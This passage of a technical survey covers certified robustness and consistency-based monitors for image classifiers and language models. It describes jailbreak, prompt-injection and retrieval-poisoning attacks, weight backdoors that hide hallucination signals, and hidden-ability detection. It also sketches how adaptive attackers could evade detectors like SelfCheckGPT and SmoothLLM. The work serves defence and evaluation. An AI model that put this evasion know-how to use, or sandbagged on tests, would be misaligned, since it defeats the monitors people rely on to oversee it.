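The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the votes can't change completely. Cohen and colleagues then ask which classifier, among all those with the same vote share on the original image, would lose the most votes from this move. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even there, the leading label keeps a share of

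Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of size 0.5 leaves the label with at least 91% of the votes, and a change of size 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to half, so the certificate doesn't cover larger changes. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. R can't be increased without knowing more about f, because any larger change would fool some classifier with the same vote shares.

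Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a simpler bound that doesn't depend on the initial vote split. Moving the input by α changes any label's share by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1. When α and σ are both 0.5, the maximum change is about 38 percentage points.

### Why the noise tests failed and this doesn't

The noise detectors that attackers broke in 2019 and 2020 also added Gaussian noise and looked for stability, so they need to be distinguished carefully from the schemes in this section. In the earlier example, a photograph lies 0.23 from a flat boundary. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.23, exactly the distance to the boundary. Moving the photograph by 0.46, twice that radius, made the wrong label as stable as the right one had been.

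The certificate isn't violated, because 0.46 is outside the radius. But the altered image has a valid certificate of its own, with the same radius of 0.23, for the wrong label. Because that label is stable under noise, a noise detector classifies the image as unaltered. The stability only shows that nobody changed the label with a move smaller than 0.23.

That weaker conclusion is still useful if the defender assumes a budget, meaning a limit on how much the attacker can change an image. Suppose a system accepts an image only when the radius around the received image is larger than the budget. Any original within the budget must then have had the same label, so the attacker can't have changed the label. The attacker can still cause a rejection by changing the image so that the votes split almost evenly, which forces the system to abstain.

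The conclusion also depends on the number of runs. The defender can't compute p_A exactly and has to use a lower bound estimated from samples. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the radius that Cohen and colleagues' method can certify with 99.9% confidence is limited:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

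Ten unanimous runs, a typical number for a consistency detector, certify practically nothing at this level of confidence.

### What smoothing costs

In the experiments, the certification procedure used 100 noisy copies to pick the leading label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary images.

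Heavier noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. The table shows the best noise level for each radius, the share of test images the classifier labelled correctly, and the share it also certified.

| Radius | σ | Correct without attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

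These radii are small for photographs of this size. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255, or every value in the image by less than one step. The usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a total distortion of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

The amount of computation is still a problem for newer models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for a large model that writes a whole answer for each sample. It develops scaling laws for how the radius shrinks with fewer samples, and certifies such models against altered images but not altered text.

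### Stickers and masks

A patch attacker can change the pixels in one small region however they like, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. This limit suits voting because a mask that covers the sticker removes all of the attacker's influence. The attacks on blurring and rounding succeeded because every copy still contained some of the attacker's changes.

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) assumes a sticker of at most 5 by 5 pixels. Its detector slides a grey 7-by-7 square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at every position. Since the square is two pixels wider than the sticker, there is a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions at which it hides the sticker entirely. In the simplest version, the detector looks for 3-by-3 blocks whose predictions all agree, and raises an alarm if different blocks agree on different labels.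 If the classifier labels the image correctly whenever the square hides the sticker, that block will agree on the true label. The attacker then cannot make another block agree on a wrong label without raising the alarm.

McCoyd and colleagues call an image certified if the system will either label it correctly or detect the attack. To certify an image, they assume the worst about every other block, so all blocks must vote for the right label before the attack. The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold on average confidence, and settings that certify more images also raise more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the most sensitive of three settings certified 77.6% of images, but it labelled only 78.8% of unaltered images correctly without an alarm, compared with 92.5% for the classifier alone. The least sensitive setting labelled 92.4% of unaltered images correctly without an alarm but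 certified only 43.8% of images.

An attacker can therefore still make this detector raise an alarm every time, which is a serious weakness in a driverless car, for example. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes the need for alarms by masking twice. It starts with a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch on a 224-by-224 photograph (about 2% of the picture), its rule gives masks 64 pixels wide, placed 33 pixels apart at six positions in each direction. A patch that sticks out of one mask then fits inside the next.

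If all 36 masked copies get the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label, adds every mask in turn as a second mask, and returns the minority label if all the results agree with it. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks before the attack. A wrong label can't win the first round unanimously, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier labels that copy correctly. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives a different label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy whose first mask hides the patch passes, because the classifier labels it correctly under every second mask.

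On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier, and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. It took about 0.67 seconds per image. Minority Reports, run with the same masks, certified up to 74.3%, but under its easier standard. PatchCleanser's certified share fell to 20.5% when the patch was half as wide and half as high as the image. The defender must estimate the patch size in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the estimate is too low.

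### Erasing part of a prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise doesn't carry over directly to text because tokens are discrete. One alternative is to delete words, much as a mask hides pixels.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence against jailbreaks that add a string of nonsense to a harmful request. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. A safety filter checks the prompt and every shortened copy, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter finds any of them harmful. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens at the end, one of the copies is exactly the original request. The added tokens can't affect the filter's verdict on that copy, so the system blocks the prompt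 whenever the filter recognises the original request as harmful.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. This was 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%.

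Each extra copy adds another chance of a false alarm, and the number of copies grows quickly as the attacker is allowed to add more tokens in more places. An added suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt, the system has to check every combination of positions. A 30-token prompt then needs about 4,500 copies for up to three added tokens and about 770,000 for up to six. The DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt at six tokens. Llama 2 began to flag too many safe prompts even when the added tokens formed a single block, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at a block length of 12.

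They also tried a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened copies. It caught more than 90% of suffixes optimized to fool the DistilBERT filter, but it has no certificate. This detection rate probably depends on the suffixes losing their effect when partly erased. If an attacker found a 20-token suffix that worked until all 20 tokens were erased, only the copy without any of the suffix would expose the request, and the faster version would check that copy only about 30% of the time.

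The full version is guaranteed to resist such a suffix only if the attacker leaves the request itself intact. The guarantee does not cover reworded requests or the 8% of requests that Llama 2 misses even without a suffix.

### One answer per document

Many assistants search for documents and give them to the model along with the question, which lets an attacker plant a false document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each of ten retrieved passages separately and then combines the answers, so a forged passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

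For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose one forged passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving nine genuine passages. If their votes split five to three, with one abstention, the forgery can bring the runner-up only to four, so the result is certified. If they split five to four, the forgery can force a tie, so the result is not certified.

Free-form answers are harder to count because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that occur often enough. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must occur in at least two answers. One forged passage can't get a new word past this threshold alone, but it can push a word from one genuine answer over it. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination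 of such borderline keywords and take the worst result. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each next token. One forged passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so it can't overturn a lead of more than 1.

The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, both now old, with 100 questions per dataset. With one forged passage among ten, the certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. With five forged passages, the certified accuracy was zero. Without an attack, accuracy was mostly close to an ordinary system's, and answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

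A certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and testing against actual attacks gives an upper bound. On one set of short-answer questions, the keyword version with Mistral had a certified accuracy of 38% and answered 72% correctly under two published attacks, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures.

Later methods change what the defender assumes. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that rank higher or come from more reliable sources, whereas Xiang and colleagues had ignored rankings because attackers can manipulate them. *ReliabilityRAG*'s guarantee holds only with high probability. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from random subsets of the documents. In its standard test, one of eight documents is poisoned and each subset has three documents, so about 63% of subsets contain no poisoned document.

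Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGSentinel* that attackers can imitate or optimize against consistency between texts. Their method instead measures how each document shifts a model's hidden states and drops the outliers. They prove that it keeps only clean documents if most documents are clean and the poisoned ones are sufficiently separated from the rest. The second condition is riskier to assume than a limit on the number of poisoned documents, because the attacker writes those documents and can try to make them resemble clean ones. Quan and colleagues report that the method stayed effective against attackers who knew the whole pipeline, but this result comes from testing and is not part of the proof.

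### A certified answer can be wrong

These proofs refer to the truth only through the labels on a test set. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the share of labelled photographs that the classifier gets right under every pair of masks. The right label for a new photograph is unknown, so the figure is only an estimate of how often the guarantee applies.

The same gap appears when the votes are a language model's own samples. *CITE* (2026) gives a statistical test that certifies which answer a model gives most often, using budgets of 64 to 1,024 samples. The test settles whether a lead is due to chance, but the most common answer may still be false. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that voting amplifies whichever answer is most likely, right or wrong. With nine attempts at each problem, a wrong answer won the vote 28.4% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and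 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B.

RobustRAG can't help if seven of ten genuine web pages repeat the same mistake. The mistake would win the vote, and a single forged page couldn't change the result.

The proofs also treat the model as fixed. If someone fine-tunes it, the old certificates no longer apply, and new ones may be useless. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" gives the same answer under any amount of noise, so its p_A is 1 and its radius is infinite. Training that rewarded a large radius without checking the labels could produce such a classifier, and the theorem would still hold.

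Certificates for training exist when the tampering is limited. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing to training data, and its guarantee holds if the attacker flips no more than a certain number of labels. There is no such limit on an attacker who can edit the weights directly, or on a training process that adjusts all of them at every step.

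## Attack experiments on hallucination detectors for language models

To get a false answer past a consistency detector, an attacker has to make the model give the same false answer on most runs. An attack can produce false answers while making them less consistent. Most published attacks are designed only to produce false answers, and in the experiments below, nobody tuned an attack against a detector that compares sampled answers. This section covers only false answers, because monitors for jailbreaks and prompt injection face attackers with other goals.

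Suppose a model gives either the right answer to a question or one particular wrong answer, which comes up with probability p. The entropy of its answers rises and then falls as p grows:

| Chance of the wrong answer | 5% | 25% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

An attacker who raises p from 5% to 50% makes the model much less reliable, but also raises the entropy, which makes the question look much more suspicious. Raising p to 95% returns the entropy to its original value. A study that records only whether the model made a mistake doesn't show how far the attack raised p.

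### Rewording a question until the model errs

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, search for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" might become a question about which number gives 24 when doubled. If x₀ is the original question and y* is the wrong option the model finds most likely, the attack looks for the wording x that solves

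maximize log P(y* | x), where x means the same as x₀ and reads like ordinary language

In each round, one language model writes three rewordings of each current candidate. The attack keeps those that make the wrong option more likely than the best wording so far does, and a second language model rejects any that change the meaning. The three best go into the next round, and the attack runs for up to 30 rounds. The attacker needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

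The test used 347 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, all of which the main target models had favoured the right option on under the original wording. The attack succeeded on a question if, within 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that another model judged to be a hallucination. On a subset of 218 questions, it succeeded on 80% with Llama-3.2-3B, 81% with Llama-3.1-8B and 37% with Qwen2.5-7B. The original wording produced at least one such error in 30 tries on 48%, 64% and 10% of the questions, respectively. An older attack that uses gradients to choose tokens did worse than the original wording, because the nonsense it added made the target answer less likely from the start.

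Some of these successes may be correct answers to questions whose meaning changed slightly when they were reworded. Two people checked rewordings that the judge model had accepted as equivalent to the original. One agreed with only 77% of them, and the other with only 68%.

*REALISTA* (2026) searches a larger space of wordings. For each question, it collects changes to the model's internal representation that correspond to valid rewordings, then optimizes mixtures of them. It matched or beat earlier realistic attacks on open models and succeeded against large reasoning models answering in free form, where the earlier attacks had failed. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) also elicits errors by adding linguistic nuances to the query.

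These attacks all optimize for error, not for agreement among samples. But SECA's objective also partly favours agreement, because a wrong option with a probability close to 1 will come up on nearly every run. Liang and colleagues didn't run a detector, but they reported how often each attack worked on a single try, which indirectly measures consistency.

### Would asking again expose the error?

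The table averages their results over 16 subjects. The last column divides the single-try figure for the reworded question by the 30-try figure, to estimate roughly how often the model erred on the questions it got wrong at least once. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered only about a third of the questions.

| Model | Original: any error in 30 tries | Original: error on one try | Reworded: any error in 30 tries | Reworded: error on one try | Error rate on affected questions |
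|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 11% | under 1% | 47% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47% | 4% | 81% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 7% | 83% | 29% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2% | under 1% | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | under 1% | 33% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23% | 4% | 66% | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | under 1% | 28% | 18% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5% | 1% | 35% | 25% | 71% |
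| GPT-4 | 6% | 1% | 34% | 29% | 85% |

Nobody ran the detectors, so the following is inferred from these figures. The Llama models still answered most reworded questions correctly most of the time. If a model errs on 28% of tries, always with the same wrong option, the entropy of ten samples will exceed a threshold of 0.5 about 82% of the time. The detector would flag the attack, but often when the model's answer was right.

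GPT-4 erred on fewer questions but much more consistently. At an error rate of 85%, at least nine of ten answers would match about 54% of the time, and the detector would not flag them. Error rates vary around this average, and questions with rates near 100% would almost always pass. So SECA seems to have produced some errors that the detector would usually miss, even though it was not optimized to evade detection.

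Asking GPT-4 the original question again would expose nearly all of its errors, because it answered that wording incorrectly on only about 1% of tries. This figure overstates how well the check would work in general, since the researchers had chosen questions that the main target models answered correctly. The detector also needs the original wording. If a user happens to type the wording that causes errors, no other version exists, and if someone alters the question before it reaches the model, a detector placed after the alteration receives only the altered version.

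A detector could instead make its own rewordings of the question, as SAC3 does. SECA may try up to 270 wordings to find one that the model answers wrongly, so a wording chosen at random would probably get the right answer. But an attacker who expected this check could look for a question that the model answers wrongly under several rewordings at once. The attackers of image detectors similarly optimized over many altered copies of a picture.

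### Questions about a supplied document

Many assistants answer from a document rather than from memory. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, keep the document fixed and let the attacker change only the question. The attack looks for the rewording q′ that maximizes

E[ H(q′, c, y) ], where q′ and the original question imply each other

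Here c is the document, y is the model's answer, and H is a score (not an entropy) that rises as the answer departs from the document. Sharma and colleagues adapted several existing attacks to this goal. Some use the model's gradients or token probabilities, and others use only its answers.

The table gives the range of success rates across five commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for the two attacks with access only to the models' answers. An attack succeeded if a model that had answered a question faithfully stopped doing so after the question was reworded without changing its meaning. In PAIR, a language model revises the question based on a judge's score. The other attack is a version of SECA that uses the judge's score instead of token probabilities.

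| Documents | PAIR | SECA, answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Financial filings | 12–24% | 16–51% |
| General topics | 16–24% | 10–40% |
| Passages with deliberately false content | 35–50% | 47–70% |

The highest rates need careful interpretation, because the faithful answer to a question about a false passage is false, so a model that abandons the passage may be giving the true answer. Refusals also count as failures. In the version of SECA that used token probabilities, 56% of successful attacks involved the model declining to answer, hedging or claiming to lack information, as expected from an objective that rewarded the phrase "Unable to answer". For the answers-only version, the figure was 23%, and faulty reasoning was the most common problem.

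The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This makes the wordings easier to compare, but it removes the variation that a sampling-based detector measures. Sharma and colleagues cite SelfCheckGPT and name self-consistency checks as a defence to study later.

### Planting a false statement

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty under attack. The attacker sits between the user and the model, perhaps in a malicious browser extension, and can add text to the question but can't see the answer. One attack adds an instruction to answer incorrectly. Another puts a false statement before the question, such as a claim that the wrong scientist won a Nobel Prize. A third adds an unrelated statement. The attacker writes each addition once, without access to the model's weights or any feedback from the detector, so these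 are static attacks.

The experiments covered seven models and 3,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions. The researchers attacked only questions that a model had answered correctly without interference, and generated ten answers to each. On average, the wrong-answer instruction succeeded 55.3% of the time, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated statement 26.3%.

To measure uncertainty, Fastowski and colleagues averaged three token-level measures over the ten sampled answers: entropy, perplexity and the probability of the chosen tokens. They didn't group the answers by meaning or check them against each other, so the study didn't test a sampling-based detector. The table shows the average entropy for four of the models on TriviaQA, one of the three question sets, with the share of wrong answers in brackets.

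| Model | No attack | Wrong-answer instruction | False statement | Unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 (35%) | 0.12 (7%) | 0.15 (6%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (25%) | 0.33 (39%) | 0.48 (18%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (73%) | 0.22 (64%) | 0.25 (30%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (43%) | 0.19 (69%) | 0.28 (24%) |

The instruction made every model much less certain, probably because it leaves the model to choose which wrong answer to give, while a false statement supplies one. With Phi-3.5-mini, the false statement caused errors on 69% of the questions while the average entropy fell slightly. On another question set, HotpotQA, it also caused errors on 69%, and entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26.

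Wrong answers under attack still tended to be less certain than right ones. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on the three measures to separate attacked questions from unattacked ones. Classifiers trained for a single attack had an average AUROC of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated statement. One trained on all three attacks together scored just 0.59.

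That drop is hard to explain. A defender could run the three specialized classifiers side by side and flag a question if any of them detected an attack, which ought to score above 0.59 even with the extra false alarms. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the attacks produce such different levels of uncertainty that a general classifier finds no common pattern. They also point out that the model had answered all the unattacked examples correctly, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognize wrong answers instead of attacks.

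The attacks used against the classifiers were not designed to keep uncertainty low, and a small change of wording shows how much this could matter. The researchers replaced the instruction to answer wrongly with one to think of an alternative answer, a wording they had not searched for. The new instruction was less effective on average, but on Llama-2-13B it still caused errors on 43% of TriviaQA questions, and entropy fell to 0.11, below the 0.19 measured without an attack.

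An adaptive attacker would try many false statements and keep those that produced a wrong answer with low uncertainty. An attacker who can't see the victim's answers could still test the statements on another copy of the model. Fastowski and colleagues leave such attackers to future work. In the image experiments, detectors that caught most static attacks often missed nearly all adaptive ones, which is a reason to expect a large difference here too.

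### Changing the model instead of the question

An attacker who can change a model's weights can prepare the model before the detector runs. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. STRIP, a detector from 2019, blends each input picture with several others and compares the predicted labels. Blending usually changes the label of an ordinary picture, but a strong trigger still forces the attacker's label. STRIP therefore flags a picture when its predictions have low entropy, meaning that they vary little across the blends.

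STRIP's detection depends on the trigger overpowering whatever is blended with it. An attacker who controls training could try to create a weaker trigger that works only on certain images, or train the network to give varied labels to blended copies.

*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that changes how uncertain a language model appears without changing its answer. When the trigger is present, the model's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question move towards a distribution the attacker chose, while the most likely option stays the same. These probabilities then mislead users who rely on them to judge the model's confidence. The attack targeted the probabilities rather than a comparison of sampled answers.

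*CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a test of hallucination detectors. The attacker has full access to an open model and trains a small addition to its weights, while the detectors stay unchanged. The attacker has no labelled hallucinations from the test set, and aims to make the model's internal signals look normal when a detector examines an answer.

To separate hiding from eliciting, Min and colleagues kept the answer text fixed. They took existing answers that people had labelled as accurate or hallucinated, and ran the same text through the original and altered versions of each model. Any change in a detector's score must then come from the weights. All six detectors read signals from a single run. Two of them are perplexity and the semantic entropy probe, and the others work as follows:

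- Maximum token entropy finds the point at which the model was least sure of the next token.
- The hidden-state score measures how widely the model's internal vectors spread out.
- The attention score measures how strongly each token in the answer attends to itself.
- The ICR probe compares changes in the internal vectors from layer to layer with the model's attention.

The table gives their AUROC before and after the attack.

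| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.57 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| Attention score | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.72 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.62 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.46 |
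| ICR probe | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.77 → 0.60 |

The first three detectors already had low scores, so they could not fall much further, and token entropy improved slightly on two models. The better detectors lost the most. The semantic entropy probe's AUROC fell below 0.5 on all four models, meaning it scored accurate answers as slightly more suspicious than hallucinated ones. Reversing its scores on Llama-3-8B would have given an AUROC of 0.59, but a defender would first have to notice the problem.

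Detection rates fell further than AUROC. At thresholds set on the original models for a 5% false positive rate, every detector except the ICR probe caught at most 3.4% of hallucinations after the attack. Most had caught few before the attack too; the semantic entropy probe, for example, had caught between 4% and 11%. The study also gives a 98% detection rate for the ICR probe on the unaltered Llama-2 model, but the false positive rate can't have been 5% there, because the AUROC would then be at least 0.93, and it was 0.71.

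Part of the damage came from the attack shifting all of a detector's scores together. Min and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 by choosing new thresholds for four of the detectors using scores from the altered model. The hidden-state score had caught 9.0% of hallucinations before the attack and none after it. With a new threshold it caught 10.8%, so recalibration reversed the whole loss. The attention score fell from 10.2% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%, so the attack had removed most of the difference between its scores for accurate and hallucinated answers.

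CORVUS did not test SelfCheckGPT, full semantic entropy or any other detector that draws several answers, so its result for the semantic entropy probe doesn't apply to them. The probe learns which internal patterns accompanied disagreement among the original model's sampled answers. If the weights change, those patterns can change while the sampled answers vary as much as before. A defender could check for this by drawing new answers from the altered model, and could use them to train a new probe without any labelled errors. CORVUS did not test this defence.

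Because the text was held fixed, the experiment also doesn't show what the altered models would write on their own. In a check of 500 prompts, the models still produced readable answers without refusing or repeating themselves, but Min and colleagues didn't measure whether accuracy changed. They recommend checking answers against outside evidence or a second model.

### What a direct test would need

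None of these studies optimizes against SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, so they don't measure how well those detectors withstand adaptive attacks. A direct test would have to count an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong and the detector's score stays below a threshold fixed in advance on ordinary questions. It would also have to count refusals separately and have people check that reworded questions keep their meaning.

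For short answers, SECA's objective is a reasonable starting point. The attacker would choose a wrong answer and raise the total probability of all the wordings that express it. If that total reaches 95%, little probability is left for other answers, so the semantic entropy must be low. The attacker wouldn't need a gradient through the grouping step. The attack on the dropout detector similarly left the variance out of its loss.

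Longer answers require sampling during the search. SECA's settings allow up to 270 rewordings per question, so drawing ten samples for each would mean generating up to 2,700 answers and comparing their meanings. Noise would also produce false successes. A wording that gives the wrong answer 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing at least nine matching answers out of ten, so if all 270 wordings were like this, about 40 would seem to pass by luck. The attacker would have to retest promising wordings with new samples, and the final evaluation would need another new set.

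SelfCheckGPT would need its own attack, because its variants treat missing information differently. The variant that measures contradiction gives a low score when the other samples are too vague to contradict a false sentence. An attacker might therefore look for a prompt that produces one specific false claim in the main answer and vague text in the other samples. This would fail against the variant that checks whether each sample supports the sentence, because the false claim would have to recur in the samples.

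A test that alters the model's weights could be simpler. An attacker could fine-tune the model on one false statement in many different wordings, since similar repetition makes its answers about true facts stable. Sampled answers to the direct question would then probably agree. Making the answers to related questions agree too would be harder, because a model trained to give the wrong year for a bridge's opening might still give the right age for the bridge. The test should therefore include reworded and logically related questions, and let the defender reset thresholds on the altered model.

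The SECA figures suggest that an input attack would be harder on some models than on others. For GPT-4, the attacker might only have to select the most stable errors the existing search finds. For Llama-3.2-3B, the typical successful rewording produces an error on about 28% of tries, and it would have to produce the same error on about 90%. Nobody has shown that rewording alone can do that.

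## Attack experiments on consistency monitors for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hidden ability

A model can misbehave without saying anything false. It may help with something its designers prohibited, obey instructions hidden in an email, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. Researchers have built consistency detectors for all three, usually calling them monitors or defences. Some treat an output as suspicious if it changes, and one does so if it stays the same.

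| Monitor | What it changes between runs | Warning sign | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Random characters in the prompt | A harmful answer disappears | Attack prompts depend on exact characters |
| JailGuard | Characters, words or parts of an image | The answers differ | Attack prompts are fragile in general |
| MELON | The user's request | The agent's actions stay the same | A hijacked agent ignores its user |
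| Noise injection | The model's weights | Test scores rise | Noise breaks the pretence before the ability |

### SmoothLLM

GCG, an early automated jailbreak, adds a string of near-nonsense to a harmful request. It succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that some ways of randomly changing 10% of the string's characters cut the success rate to below 1%.

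The defence copies the whole prompt N times, changes a few characters at random in each copy, and has the model answer them all. A judge then decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are, the defence returns a harmful answer, and otherwise it returns a harmless one. The vote selects an answer but doesn't flag the attack. With two copies, GCG's success rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2, and with more than six it fell below 1% on both.

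If α is the chance that an altered copy gets a harmless answer, the defence holds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten altered copies and an α of 0.8, the defender has a 99.4% chance of stopping the attack. But if the attack survives most changes and α is only 0.3, the chance falls to 15%, which is worse than the 30% from a single altered copy.

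Robey and colleagues derive α by assuming that an attack string stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change, an assumption the erase-and-check certificate did not need. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM instead.

Jailbreaks written in ordinary language don't depend on exact characters. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a request in readable prose, on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested an attack that works on the meaning of a prompt:

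| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM, three kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 48–62% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 56–78% |
| Semantic attack | 92% | 96–100% |

The semantic attack did better with the defence in place. The paper attributes this to safety training that didn't cover garbled prompts, which made the model less likely to refuse them. Voting may also have contributed, since an attack that works on most copies wins nearly every vote.

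Robey and colleagues ran their own adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. They couldn't compute gradients through random character changes, so they attacked a differentiable substitute for the defence and tried the resulting strings on the real one. These strings worked no better than strings made for an undefended model. In the image experiments, a similar result was often a sign of a weak attack. They also tested only attacks from the GCG family, whose strings are the most likely to fail when characters change, which is the weakness SmoothLLM relies on.

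The defence also makes the model less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### JailGuard

SmoothLLM has to recognize harmful answers, which doesn't work for many prompt injections. If hidden text makes a spam filter answer "not spam", for example, the answer looks harmless. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the answers with each other, regardless of whether they are harmful.

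JailGuard makes up to eight variants of an input, for example by deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. It turns the model's answers into vectors and measures how similar each pair is. It then rescales each answer's list of similarities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution Q, and compares the distributions:

D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σ Qᵢ(x) ln( Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x) )

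JailGuard flags the input if D for any pair of answers exceeds a threshold (0.02 for text on GPT-3.5). Suppose two of three answers are identical and the third, a refusal, has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The distributions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the identical answers and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the refusal, so D is 0.19 and JailGuard flags the input. If the third answer's similarity to the others were 0.9, D would be 0.005 and the input would pass.

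When the changes defeat an attack on every variant, the model refuses them all and D is low. JailGuard therefore has a special rule that flags any input whose variants all get refusals. D is also low when an attack works on every variant, but no such rule covers that case.

On 11,000 ordinary and attack inputs covering 15 types of attack, JailGuard correctly classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the images. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was only "over 80%", so it may wrongly flag almost one in five of them, whereas most of the image studies allowed 5%. All 15 attack types existed before the detector, so these are static results. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail on attacks it hasn't seen. An adaptive attacker would look for a prompt that works on most variants, and the results against SmoothLLM suggest that such prompts exist.

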